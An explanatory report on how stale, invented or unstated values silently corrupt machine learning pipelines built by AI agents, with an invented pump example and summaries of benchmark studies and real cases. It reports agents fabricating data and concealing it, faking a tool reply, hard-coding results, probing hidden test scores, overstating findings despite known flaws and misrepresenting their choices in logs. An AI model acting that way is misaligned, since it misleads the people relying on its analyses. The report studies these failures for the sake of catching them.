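# How one unchecked assumption can invalidate a machine learning pipeline built by AI agents

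## How a wrong value passes through a pipeline unseen

A machine learning pipeline is a series of stages, each using the output of earlier ones, that turns raw data into a trained model and the decisions based on it. A typical pipeline loads data, cleans it, converts its units, joins it with other records and attaches labels, which are the right answers the model has to learn. It then trains the model, tests it on examples not used in training, and passes the predictions to a report, a schedule or another program. Company systems have more parts. According to *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), a production pipeline at LinkedIn also includes settings for training across many machines and fixed interfaces that every new model has to fit.

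AI agents now write and run much of a machine learning pipeline. An agent here is an AI model that plans, writes and runs code, and uses tools over many steps with little human direction. *DSArena* (2026), which compares agents by how people judge their analyses, lists data preparation, statistical analysis, modelling and report writing among the work they automate.

In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) gave agents two hours per task to build predictors of wear and failure for bearings, engines, batteries and other equipment. They then tested the predictors on machines the agents had never seen. The strongest agent delivered a working program in all 58 of its runs and, on three of four datasets, beat published methods on average. But in five of the 58 runs, the program did worse than an untuned baseline, even though it ran as smoothly as the others.

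### Assumptions and silent errors

An assumption is any value, definition or choice that a pipeline relies on without establishing it, such as a unit, a constant, a date range or a rule for what counts as a failure. Every pipeline relies on assumptions, and most of them are probably fine. Some go wrong because they rest on a fabricated value, one that the agent made up and presented as measured, computed or looked up. A stale value was once correct but no longer is. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that takes a count from a database and saves it. Somebody corrects the underlying records on 10 March, but the old count later goes into a fraud report. Other assumptions are never stated, such as the time zone of a log file.

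A silent error is a wrong result delivered with no crash, warning or admission of failure. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in one data-analysis agent's work on 1,054 benchmark tasks. The agent scored zero on 580 tasks, and on 405 of those (69.8%) it gave a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting any trouble. In a typical case, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side but didn't specify how to pair the rows, so the software paired every row of one ranking with every row of the other and returned a tidy 25-row table. Only some of the tasks involved machine learning, and a different agent would have produced different numbers, so the figures are evidence that silent failure is common, but not a rate to expect elsewhere.

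### An invented example: 1,000 pumps

This invented example uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A company asks an agent to predict which of its 1,000 pumps will fail, using vibration sensors. The agent builds a pipeline with five stages and leaves something unchecked in each.

| Stage | What the agent does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Converts raw sensor readings to vibration in mm/s | A calibration factor |
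| 2 | Joins the maintenance logs to the readings | The time zone of the logs |
| 3 | Trains the model | A learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) |
| 4 | Writes a report for management | An electricity price |
| 5 | Schedules repairs | The number of repair crews |

Suppose only the calibration factor is wrong. The agent took the former value of 1.0 from an old document, but the correct factor is now 1.25, so a pump that vibrates at 12 mm/s enters the data at 9.6 mm/s.

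The company counts a pump as failing when its vibration exceeds 10 mm/s. In the agent's test period, 100 pumps exceed that limit. With the old factor, a pump has to vibrate at more than 12.5 mm/s before its converted reading exceeds the limit, and only 40 do. The other 60 go into the data as healthy. The model then finds 36 of the 40 apparent failures and raises no false alarms, so its recall, the share of failing pumps that it finds, appears to be 90%.

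| | What the agent reports | What is true of the same model | With the right factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing pumps | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Found | 36 | 36 | 90 |
| Missed | 4 | 64 | 10 |
| Recall | 90% | 36% | 90% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the agent would have built an equally good model from correct data. Under that assumption, the stale factor leads to 54 extra missed failures (64 minus 10), which cost the company €270,000 at €5,000 each.

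Nothing after stage 1 malfunctions. The training code fits the labels it receives, the report quotes the recall correctly, and the schedule has a slot for all 36 pumps on the list. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long data analyses, uses the category "cascade error" for a step that is reasonable given what it inherited and would be right, or nearly right, if somebody corrected the earlier result. A reviewer who checked stages 2 to 5 one at a time, however carefully, would find no mistake.

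### Why the score stays at 90%

The agent tested its model on data kept out of training, and the model passed despite the error. The agent had prepared the test data with the same stage 1 code as the training data, so the test labels contain the same wrong factor.

The agent's test labels mark a pump as failing when 1.0 × *r* is above 10, where *r* is the raw sensor reading, but the pump is actually failing when 1.25 × *r* is above 10. The agent computes recall by comparing the model's predictions with the test labels, and neither uses the factor 1.25. The agent would report 90% recall whether the true factor were 1.0, 1.25 or 1.5, so that result is not evidence that the assumed factor is correct.

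Any evidence that does not pass through stage 1 would help reveal the error, such as a mechanic's reading from a handheld meter, the current calibration certificate, or a record showing that about 100 pumps failed in a comparable period last year. Adding more test pumps would not help, because the agent would convert their readings with the same factor. Keeping test data separate from training data guards against a different fault, a model that has memorised its examples.

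The wrong labels can also lead an agent to reject a better model. *stratum* (2026) describes agents of this type as generating and running large numbers of candidate pipelines, using the score on held-out data to guide the search. Suppose one candidate flagged 90 of the 100 truly failing pumps, 36 labelled as failures and 54 labelled healthy. Scored against the agent's labels, it would have the same 90% recall as before, plus 54 false alarms. The agent would reject it because of those 54 pumps, even though they are truly failing and account for the €270,000 cost.

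*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) measured this effect in medical imaging by scoring one model's outlines of neck vertebrae and discs on 76 scans against two sets of reference outlines. The model scored 0.897 against outlines that experts had checked, on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap. It scored 0.973 against outlines from a second model, trained on some of the same expert labels. The two models had learned some of the same mistakes, so comparing them could not reveal those mistakes. Scores against the second model also varied about four times less from scan to scan, and the paper suggests treating such low variation as a warning that the reference is too closely related to the model being tested.

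In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) tested something closer to the pump case by putting the same artificial labelling errors into training and validation data. Their models still appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong. They describe the experiment only briefly, and both work in data labelling, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but the direction of the result is consistent with the pump arithmetic.

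Accidental mistakes have a similar but weaker effect. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. Larger models reproduced the systematic errors more faithfully than smaller ones, so on the mislabelled examples they scored better against the original labels and worse against the corrected ones. Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of models at the error rates found in the study, but on the image collection ImageNet, a 6% rise in the prevalence of mislabelled test examples would have been enough to put a smaller model ahead of a larger one.

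A shared choice can let a wrong value through a pipeline without anyone making a mistake. Papers that predict the remaining life of simulated jet engines usually cap that life at 125 cycles before they compute the error, so an engine with 190 cycles left counts as having 125. Chen and colleagues had their strongest agent rebuild four published methods. Under the cap, three of the four came close to their published errors, at 13.7 to 18.7 cycles. When the agent refitted the methods to the true remaining life and they were scored against it, all four were off by 31 to 37 cycles on the same engines. Because of the refitting, this does not compare identical predictions, as the neck scan example does. The cap is a stated convention that researchers in the field know about, but a maintenance planner who reads only the headline error may not know about it.

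The same logic applies to the tests an agent writes for its own code. Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that if an agent misreads a specification and writes both the program and the tests from that misreading, the two will agree and both be wrong. They did not observe this themselves, as the programs in their study were correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, only 52.7% of the stages in which an agent's last self-test passed also passed hidden tests. Shared misreadings can't explain all of these failures, because ordinary gaps in the agents' tests would also lower the figure. The benchmark also covered software development with no model training.

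### Errors that crash and errors that wash out

Most wrong values do less damage than the calibration factor. Some stop the program. For example, if the sensor supplier renames a column, stage 1 halts with an error message when it tries to read the old name, and the agent fixes the code in a few minutes.

*ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) tested data pipelines written by eleven AI models and counted crashes separately from silent wrong answers. These pipelines update a table as new records arrive and do not train anything. Between 86% and 100% of each model's pipelines passed a single run on clean data. Kothari then replayed the same records late, twice, out of order or after a crash. Among the pipelines that had passed, the share that now silently produced a wrong table ranged from 7.0% for the best model to 79.2% for the worst. Adding a new column partway through never caused a silent error,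 because pipelines that referred to the column too early crashed. Kothari designed the 40 tasks to provoke trouble, so the results show that a pipeline can pass a clean run and still be wrong, but not how often real pipelines fail.

Other errors, such as sensor noise, fade as data accumulate because some readings come out a little high and others a little low. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) describes an observed value as the true value plus a random error plus a systematic error, and notes that the random part cancels out over enough observations. If single pump readings scatter by about 1 mm/s, and the scatter is independent from one reading to the next, the average of 100 readings scatters by about 0.1 mm/s. The error from the stale factor does not shrink. A pump truly at 12 mm/s still averages 9.6 mm/s, and the extra readings only make that wrong figure look more precise.

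Comparing several sources has the same limit. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), on errors in data collected from scientific papers, notes that correct values from independent sources outnumber a random error, but a wrong value can become the majority when everyone misreads a unit convention in the same way. Statistics alone cannot then distinguish it from the correct value.

A model can still predict well despite a systematic error in its inputs, if the error doesn't affect the labels. If the company had labelled failures from mechanics' inspections and used the sensor readings only as inputs, a factor of 1.0 instead of 1.25 would have shrunk every input by the same proportion, both in training and in use. Most models would then have learned a correspondingly lower danger level. The wrong factor matters here because the pipeline also compares the readings from stage 1 with a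 fixed limit of 10 mm/s to decide which pumps to label as failing.

### Likelihood, dependence and visibility

People often call an assumption "risky" without saying whether they mean that it is likely to be wrong, that much depends on it, or that its failure would be hard to see. An assumption can have one of these properties without the others. The electricity price changes often and may well be out of date, but it affects only one line of the report, and anyone with a recent bill can spot the error. A poor learning rate could ruin the whole model, but it would also lower the test score, since the labels do not depend on it, and the agent would try another. The number of crews affects only the schedule, and a wrong number becomes obvious the first morning a crew fails to turn up.

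The calibration factor is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the final result or decision would change if it were wrong. No score inside the pipeline would change to reveal the error. The factor may also have gone unchanged for years, which makes it look like the safest value in the pipeline.

Reliability engineers have rated these properties separately for decades. In failure mode and effect analysis, which the US military developed in the 1940s, they rate each possible failure for severity, occurrence and the chance of catching it before it reaches the user, as IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* explains. They then multiply the three ratings to decide which failures to address first. Everyday definitions of risk tend to leave out the chance of detection. ICH (2023), the international body that harmonises drug regulation, gives the common definition as the probability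 of harm combined with its severity. Under that definition, an obvious failure and an unnoticed one rank the same if they are equally likely and equally severe.

Whether anyone notices an error also depends on its direction. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), which deals with automated decisions in general, notes that false alarms typically leave a trail of reviews and appeals, while missed cases leave no record. If the stale factor had been too high, mechanics would have opened up healthy pumps and complained within a week. Because it is too low, 60 failing pumps are labeled healthy and nobody writes a work order for them. When one breaks down, it looks like one of the four misses expected from a model with 90% recall. The number of breakdowns eventually reveals the problem, perhaps at the tenth, but by then the company has paid for about ten avoidable repairs.

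## How agents come to rely on invented, outdated or unstated values

The agent in the pump example copied an outdated calibration factor from an old document. In more serious cases, agents have invented sensor readings when a file was empty, typed in results after a simulation failed, and computed a total from half a table. Five studies from 2026 describe such cases. Many of the studies' tasks come from physics, statistics or office data work and don't involve training a model. They are still relevant because they involve reading files, querying databases and running calculations, as the early steps of a machine learning pipeline do.

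### Missing data, tools and details

Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) wrote 33 research tasks for *SciIntegrity-Bench*, three for each of 11 kinds of trap, all designed so that the only correct response was to admit failure. They tested the same simple agent on every task with each of seven models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.2, Kimi 2.5 Pro, GLM 5 Pro, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2). They graded 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%) as outright misconduct, and 34.2% as either misconduct or unsound work. Claude had one run graded as misconduct, and Kimi had 12.

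The results also varied a lot by trap. No agent peeked at test data or selected only flattering metrics, but 80.9% of the runs with missing data had some problem. Yang and colleagues deliberately set traps for the agents and graded the runs themselves without measuring how well the graders agreed. The overall rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary work, and the individual cases are more useful.

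One of them resembles the pump example. The agent, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, received a file of machine sensor data with nine column headings and no rows, but reported loading 2,400 rows. It gave a vibration level of 3.50 mm/s, a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and a speed of 1,487 revolutions per minute, and named four machines that appeared nowhere in the data. It then applied the thresholds of a real industrial vibration standard and drew up a maintenance schedule, without disclosing that it had made up the readings. The script that generated them was named and structured like an ordinary data-preparation script. A model trained on some of those 2,400 rows could have scored well on the rest, for the same reason the pump model did.

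An agent may also invent values when it can't use a tool. One task required a call to a commercial AI service, but Qwen had no access key. It wrote a fake reply, including a message number and usage statistics, and delivered its analysis as if the call had gone through.

Agents also fill in missing details. Kimi had to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a written procedure for making copper nanoparticles. Where a step was marked in the notebook as incomplete, Kimi made up a centrifuge speed (4,000 revolutions per minute) and a solvent (ethanol), and falsely attributed both to a "literature correlation". A reviewer who checked only that every value had a source would have accepted both.

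Agents doing machine learning research have made similar substitutions. According to Yang and colleagues, 80% of agents' results in MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of such research, were fabricated or invalid. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) also examined the problem in their study of hidden pitfalls in AI scientist systems. The agents in MLR-Bench and the Luo study were at least a generation older than today's, so the 80% figure is probably out of date.

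### Failed computations

Agents sometimes can't get their own code to work even when they have everything they need. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers, writing all the code from scratch. They tested six set-ups: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the open-source program OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Minimax 2.7. The best set-up, Codex, scored 34% overall. It scored 78% for understanding the papers' methods but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. No set-up fully reproduced any paper.

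In several tasks, agents went from failed code to fabricated data files in three steps:

1. The agent writes plausible simulation code, which crashes, fails to converge or runs too slowly.
2. Without looking for the cause, the agent fills the required output files using a simplified formula, hard-coded numbers or a curve fitted by hand.
3. The files have the right format, so they pass a superficial check, and a reader who sees only the files can't easily tell what happened.

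In one case, an agent had to simulate a quantum system with a method that refines its answer in repeated sweeps. It wrote most of the method, but its later sweeps only repeated the warm-up stage. The plotting scripts then used exponential decay formulas with hard-coded decay constants instead of the simulation's output. Several of the resulting figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

The instructions had explicitly forbidden hard-coded outputs. Qiu and colleagues think that agents gradually drift from such instructions over long runs of writing and debugging, although they did not test that explanation separately. They describe how the substitution happens, but they don't count the fabricated files, so its frequency is unclear from their study. The equivalent in a machine learning pipeline would be an agent using a formula to fill in a table of model inputs after the job computing them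 times out.

### Incomplete output that looks complete

An agent can also get a wrong value without inventing one, when a tool returns only part of what the agent asked for. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this by breaking agents' tools. They wrote 30 tasks that required two to seven tool calls, such as reading files and querying databases, and gave each task another route to the right answer. In 2,100 runs, they introduced nine kinds of fault, including timeouts, refused permissions, locked databases and truncated data.

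| Agent's model | Correct answer | Admitted failure or no result | Wrong or unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

The two Llama models date from 2024, so a current agent would probably do better than the bottom row. But ability to recover and honesty about failure were only loosely related. Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but gave wrong answers more than three times as often.

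The kind of fault affected the rate of wrong answers more than the choice of model did. When the system refused permission to read a file, 15.3% of runs ended in a wrong answer, and in 78.1% the agent admitted it had failed. When the tool returned part of the data with no error message, 38.3% of runs ended in a wrong answer, and even DeepSeek's rate was 27.2%. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. That figure looks normal, like the wrong answers that Yan and colleagues counted in their audit of silent errors.

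The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because Kaynar and colleagues included runs in which the fault changed nothing, for example because the tool had only one row to return. This was true of 84 of the 307 runs in which the fault occurred.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the damaged data the first time it sees it and builds on it. In 91% of the runs with partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty request at most once, which doesn't fit the alternative explanation that agents retry, get confused and eventually make something up. The researchers also ran a version in which the fault always occurred at the same point and only the returned content differed. Misleading partial data led to wrong answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% when the agent received an explicit refusal.

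None of the five studies counts stale values separately, but they presumably enter a pipeline the same way. When the agent in the pump example opened the old document, the file existed, the read succeeded, and 1.0 was a reasonable calibration factor, so nothing would have prompted the agent to check the value.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor to see how many of the errors they could prevent. In the first version, another AI model judged whether the answer was made up, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 times against 46). The final version relies mostly on ordinary code, which searches the tools' outputs for the answer's main figures and recomputes simple sums, averages and counts before the answer goes out. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks that the answer addresses the question and monitors the agent's steps once an error has appeared.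 The agent can revise a rejected answer once.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and wrong or unsupported ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the data was partial, they fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor starts supervising step by step after an error message, and truncated data produces none, so it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. The code checks couldn't help much either, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. To catch that error, a check would need the expected number of rows in the table.

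### Choices among defensible analyses

An agent can cause trouble by choosing a reasonable, honestly obtained value from several candidates without mentioning the others. Scientific papers often omit details such as starting values or cut-offs, and Qiu and colleagues found that agents tended to fill the gaps with common defaults without considering whether they suited the paper. One particle physics paper described its model in terms of quark mass. The agent switched to a more modern description, also legitimate, that uses a parameter written κ. It then mistook the paper's *k*, which stood for something else, for κ, so its code mixed the two descriptions.

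Other choices depend on what the agent has already seen in the data, and these are harder to spot. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) examines how such choices affect statistical tests. A test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, because a valid test then gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. That guarantee assumes the analyst chose the analysis before looking at the data.

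Agents usually explore the data before they write an analysis script. Gunsilius and colleagues had an agent running on GPT-6-Luna analyse data on fast-food restaurants and the minimum wage about 3,000 times, each time on a random part of the data. In 94% of the runs, the agent inspected the data in the first tenth of its work. In 97.9%, it ran at least one analysis before it wrote any script file. The prompt partly encouraged this by asking for the most statistically compelling finding, but most human analysts would also look at the data first.

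The guarantee can fail even if the agent doesn't search for a good result. Gunsilius and colleagues show this with an example of two possible analyses. The first has no real effect to find, so its p-value *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent reports the first analysis with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise reports the second, so it only mildly favors the first when its result looks good.

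Overall, the agent reports the first analysis half the time. The probability that it does so and that *p* is also no greater than some threshold *u* is *u* − *u*²/2. Dividing by one half gives the false alarm rate among the reported results:

2*u* − *u*²

With a threshold of 0.05, that is 0.0975, so the mild preference nearly doubles the false alarm rate.

Real agents did much worse. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect, and asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result for 98% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol for 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 for 54%. The request puts some pressure on the agent, so a neutral question might well produce fewer significant results, but a manager could easily make the same request.

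Two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the analyses of the restaurant data methodologically sound. But when GPT-6-Luna chose how to measure employment, or whether to adjust for restaurant chain, it picked each option at least twice as often when that option gave the most significant result. A reviewer who read only one report would see a sensible measure of employment and have no reason to object.

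Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run. These corrections were unreliable because the number depended on what the agent had found in the data. GPT-6.1-Sol counted anywhere from 6 to 194 tests on different parts of the restaurant data. Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent many times on subsamples to measure how much more often it picks its analysis when the result looks good, then adjusting the p-value accordingly. In the simulated trials, this cut GPT-6-Luna's false alarm rate from 98% to 5.1%, but required 640 extra agent runs per analysis.

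Machine learning pipelines usually report a score on test data rather than a p-value, but both are valid only if the analysis was chosen without looking at its results on that data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent running on GLM-5.2 that built legitimate classifiers and then had to set how confident they should be before raising an alarm. It called the scoring service for the hidden test data 128 times and kept the thresholds that scored best, so the test score no longer measured how well the classifiers would do on new data.

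### Flaws that the agent noticed and left in place

Fei and colleagues took 100 research problems from published work and gave each one to eight combinations of a model and a harness, the software that supplies a model's tools. Six combinations paired Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other two were GPT-5 mini in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI. An AI judge then checked the logs, code, data and report from each of the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure.

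| What the judge found | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent identified a serious flaw and did not fix it | 82.5% |
| The report overstated the findings or hid negative results | 78.1% |
| The conclusion did not follow from the method | 77.5% |
| The code differed from the method described | 72.1% |
| The agent tested its work on its own synthetic data or relied on a shortcut | 69.0% |
| The agent invented results | 3% to 36%, depending on the combination |

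Agents, particularly the stronger models, invented results much less often than they carried on with a known flaw. Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 invented results in three runs each, and Qwen3.7-Max did so in 36.

The percentages are probably too high, because Fei and colleagues instructed the judge to write up 25 to 40 separate issues per run, and a judge with a quota that large will find problems in almost anything. They compared its labels with those of human experts on only 50 runs. Agreement was good overall, but they say the experts found some kinds of failure harder to label consistently, including the one at the top of the table. The gap between invented results and everything else is wide enough to remain even if many labels are wrong, but the exact order of the first five rows may change.

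In one case, an agent knew about a flaw and still passed it on. It was comparing a simple model with a neural network for forecasting the energy use of heating and cooling systems. The neural network had barely learned anything. It explained 7.6% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. Retraining the network would have been an easy fix. In the review section of its report, the agent called the comparison "uninterpretable", but the abstract opened by claiming that the simple model had beaten the neural network by 22.4%.

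Yang and colleagues saw the same behaviour at the data-cleaning stage. Kimi was analysing how flame speed changes with pressure, and noticed that the speed jumped from about 19.5 to 32.5 cm/s, although according to physics it should fall steadily. It set a cut-off at the jump, fitted a curve almost perfectly to the clean part of the data, and presented the jump as evidence of two types of combustion, without ever considering that the measurement might be wrong.

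Fei and colleagues point out that an agent's review of its own work is just more text, and that nothing in the systems they tested required the review to change the report. The same would apply to a warning in the agent's code comments, which the next stage of a pipeline will not receive if it reads only the data file.

### Mistakes and deliberate misreporting

Some of the wrong values are plainly mistakes rather than dishonesty. In one of Fei and colleagues' cases, an agent running on Qwen3.7-Max was measuring the accuracy of an AI weather model called Aurora. While averaging the errors, it divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240). This made the average error too large by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41, so the agent reported 37.9 metres instead of about 26.9. The mistake made Aurora look worse while the agent was arguing that Aurora was good,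 so the agent had nothing to gain from it.

A tenfold unit error had a more serious effect, leading an agent running on MiniMax-M3 to conclude that one kind of battery wear was practically undetectable. This contradicted the published paper the agent had started from. The agent called this a "critical finding" and did not check its units.

Most of the wrong answers about partial data look like mistakes too. Kaynar and colleagues label as "fabricated" any answer that asserts a wrong or unsupported value, whatever the reason. The agent that reported $32,000 didn't make up a number, but assumed without saying so that it had all the rows. With an added instruction never to fabricate values, wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of all runs, but for partial data they rose from 38% to 40%, because an agent can't report missing data it hasn't noticed. Preventing the agents from reasoning in writing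 before they acted raised the overall rate to 25.6%, which also suggests that many of these errors come from inattention.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment with missing data, the standard prompt told the agent not to stop, ask questions or report failure. They ran the three missing-data tasks three times on each model with these instructions and three times without them. The agents made up data about equally often, in 36 of 63 runs with the instructions and 35 of 63 without. But they hid it in 13 runs with the instructions and only two without. Because the concealment depended on the instructions, it is hard to explain as a slip. It is also not evidence that the agents wanted to deceive anyone, since the prompt had forbidden them to report failure.

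By the same counts, the agent did not complete the task with synthetic data in more than 40% of these runs. One of the paper's main claims, that all seven models generated synthetic data when the real data was missing, may therefore be true only in the sense that each model did so at least once.

Some cases fall between honest error and deception. An agent running on MiniMax-M3 was combining the results of several feeding trials and could not read the tables in one of the papers. It estimated the missing averages from an assumed weight gain of about 2,800 grams and labelled the step a "reconstruction", but then reported effect sizes with confidence intervals as though the averages had been measured. In another run, an agent submitted a program that returned a hard-coded answer. The program also contained code to search for the answer, but a switch kept it off by default. The switch must have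 been deliberate, but the agent had described the whole arrangement in the program's documentation.

An agent's explanation of its choices can also mislead. Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. After its first analysis, the agent tried several other outcomes and wrote in its log that this was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then chose one outcome because, it wrote in the same log, "it has the clearest negative estimate". The researchers reran the agent on 1,000 subsamples of the data, and it was 2.42 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result looked at least as strong as the original.

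## Reported cases from research, industry and AI laboratories

The failures described so far come mostly from experiments and benchmarks. The cases below happened during real work, and most of the accounts come from the people whose work went wrong. These accounts are detailed, but they cover only errors that someone found and chose to publish. They therefore don't show how often such failures happen, and they probably make errors look easier to catch than they are. They are most useful for tracing a single wrong value from where it entered the pipeline to where somebody noticed it.

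### A learning rate that kept changing

A developer writing for O'Reilly left an agent running overnight to improve the training script of a small model. The set-up followed autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent could edit one file, each experiment trained a model for five minutes, and a change stayed only if the model's score on validation data improved. By morning the agent had run 40 experiments. It kept nine and discarded 28, and the other three crashed. The validation score had improved by 5.9%.

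The wrong value was a learning rate, which the agent had set to 0.5. Every time the agent saved the file, a linter (a program that checks and tidies code) changed the value to 0.3 before the experiment started. The agent did not notice because it checked only the changes recorded in the project's version history, never the file that ran. From some point in the night, every experiment used a rate the agent had not chosen, and the agent used the results to plan its next experiments.

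Experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping, so the developer read the logs. Printing the learning rate at the start of each run and comparing it with the intended value would have exposed the fault at the first mismatch. The developer now plans to check the file's integrity before each experiment, which takes three lines of code.

This fault was milder than the stale factor in the pump example. The validation scores were correct for the models the agent trained, and only the record of which setting produced them was wrong. Anyone who ran the best script on a machine without the linter would train at 0.5 and might get a different result.

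The developer estimates that about four hours of computing were lost, which is hard to reconcile with the set-up. Forty experiments of five minutes each take 3 hours 20 minutes of training, and the nine unproductive ones account for only 45 minutes of that. Start-up and testing time may explain the difference. The developer doesn't report rerunning the experiments at 0.5. The agent may therefore have run out of easy improvements by experiment 30, in which case the linter wasted very little computing time.

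The same developer had an earlier problem with an unstated assumption. Agents repairing 15 sets of reusable instructions for Claude Code introduced new faults into three of them. One agent deleted a step for asking the user a question because nothing in the instructions explained why the step was there. The developer found all three faults by reading the results, but a one-line explanation of the step might have prevented the deletion.

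### A formula from the wrong system

In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes a much longer piece of work that was based on a wrong assumption. Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the debris from particle collisions. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. The plan had 102 tasks in seven stages, and within three days Claude had written a 20-page draft with equations and plots.

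The paper's central formula was wrong. It was a factorisation formula, which splits a prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, and all the later calculations depended on it. The error remained after Claude revised the draft under supervision. Schwartz did not spot it right away because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. He then told Claude to derive the faulty part from first principles, and Claude corrected the formula and recalculated what followed. Getting all the results right took about a week.

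Physicists have standard tests for calculations like this, such as checking that a general result agrees with a simpler, known one where both apply. Claude needed Schwartz to tell it which tests to run, but then ran each in about five minutes, and each exposed some bugs. Schwartz doesn't say whether any of them would have caught the copied formula, but they were quick enough to be worth running before Claude built a paper on it.

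The plots showed no sign of a problem, partly because Claude had been adjusting parameters to make them match. Schwartz had asked for a band showing three kinds of uncertainty. Claude decided that one kind was too large and left it out, then adjusted the curve because it was not smooth enough. Schwartz became suspicious because he knew what such a calculation should involve. A user without that knowledge would have had no obvious reason to doubt the professional-looking paper.

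### A definition that a new law had overtaken

The clearest reported case of a stale value comes from political science. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, had Claude Code update a 2020 paper he co-wrote on universal postal voting. The paper compared counties before and after they began mailing every voter a ballot, to see whether this changed turnout or favoured one party. It counted a California county as having switched when the county adopted the Voter's Choice Act. That was accurate for the original data, which ended in 2018.

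Claude kept the old definition and added elections up to 2024. But California had guaranteed every voter a mail ballot for the 2020 general election and later made this permanent, so Claude's data wrongly marked some counties as having no universal postal voting. In the Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science*, Hall explains that he gave Claude the old paper and its replication files to plan from, and the definition came with them.

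Claude finished in less than an hour, and Hall released the new paper on 3 January 2026. Graham Straus, a doctoral candidate, then rebuilt the data by hand for an audit dated 8 January. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) gives estimates under both definitions. The estimates below come from the version of the analysis that allows each county its own curved trend over time.

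| Estimated effect of universal postal voting, in percentage points | Claude, old definition | Audit, old definition | Audit, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Straus and Hall say Claude's most important error was leaving out some elections in Utah and Washington. Their summary of its mistakes omits the outdated definition, but the definition had a larger effect on the vote share estimate, which they treat as the main result. Adding the missing elections and correcting one county's date moved the estimate from 0.3 to 0.4, and changing the definition then moved it to 0.9.

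The 0.9 estimate may still be wrong. Its standard error is 0.4, so it passes only a lenient test of significance. Straus also points out that under the new definition every county in the study has universal postal voting from 2020 onwards, so there are no counties without it to compare them with. The elections after 2018 may therefore provide little evidence on the question, which Claude's paper did not mention. The broader findings held under either definition: turnout rose, and most of the apparent advantage to Democrats disappeared once the analysis allowed for existing trends.

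A simple check would have been to look up whether all voters in one California county that never adopted the Act received a ballot by mail in 2020. A similar check would work for a machine learning pipeline that takes its label definition from an older project. People make this kind of mistake too. When Straus first built his own data, he gave Imperial County the same wrong date as Claude had, because the official website was unclear.

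### Similar faults not attributed to agents

Wrong assumptions were spreading through automated systems long before agents wrote the code. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents a well-known example. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm scored patients by their predicted future costs, on the assumption that cost was a good proxy for need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients received lower scores.

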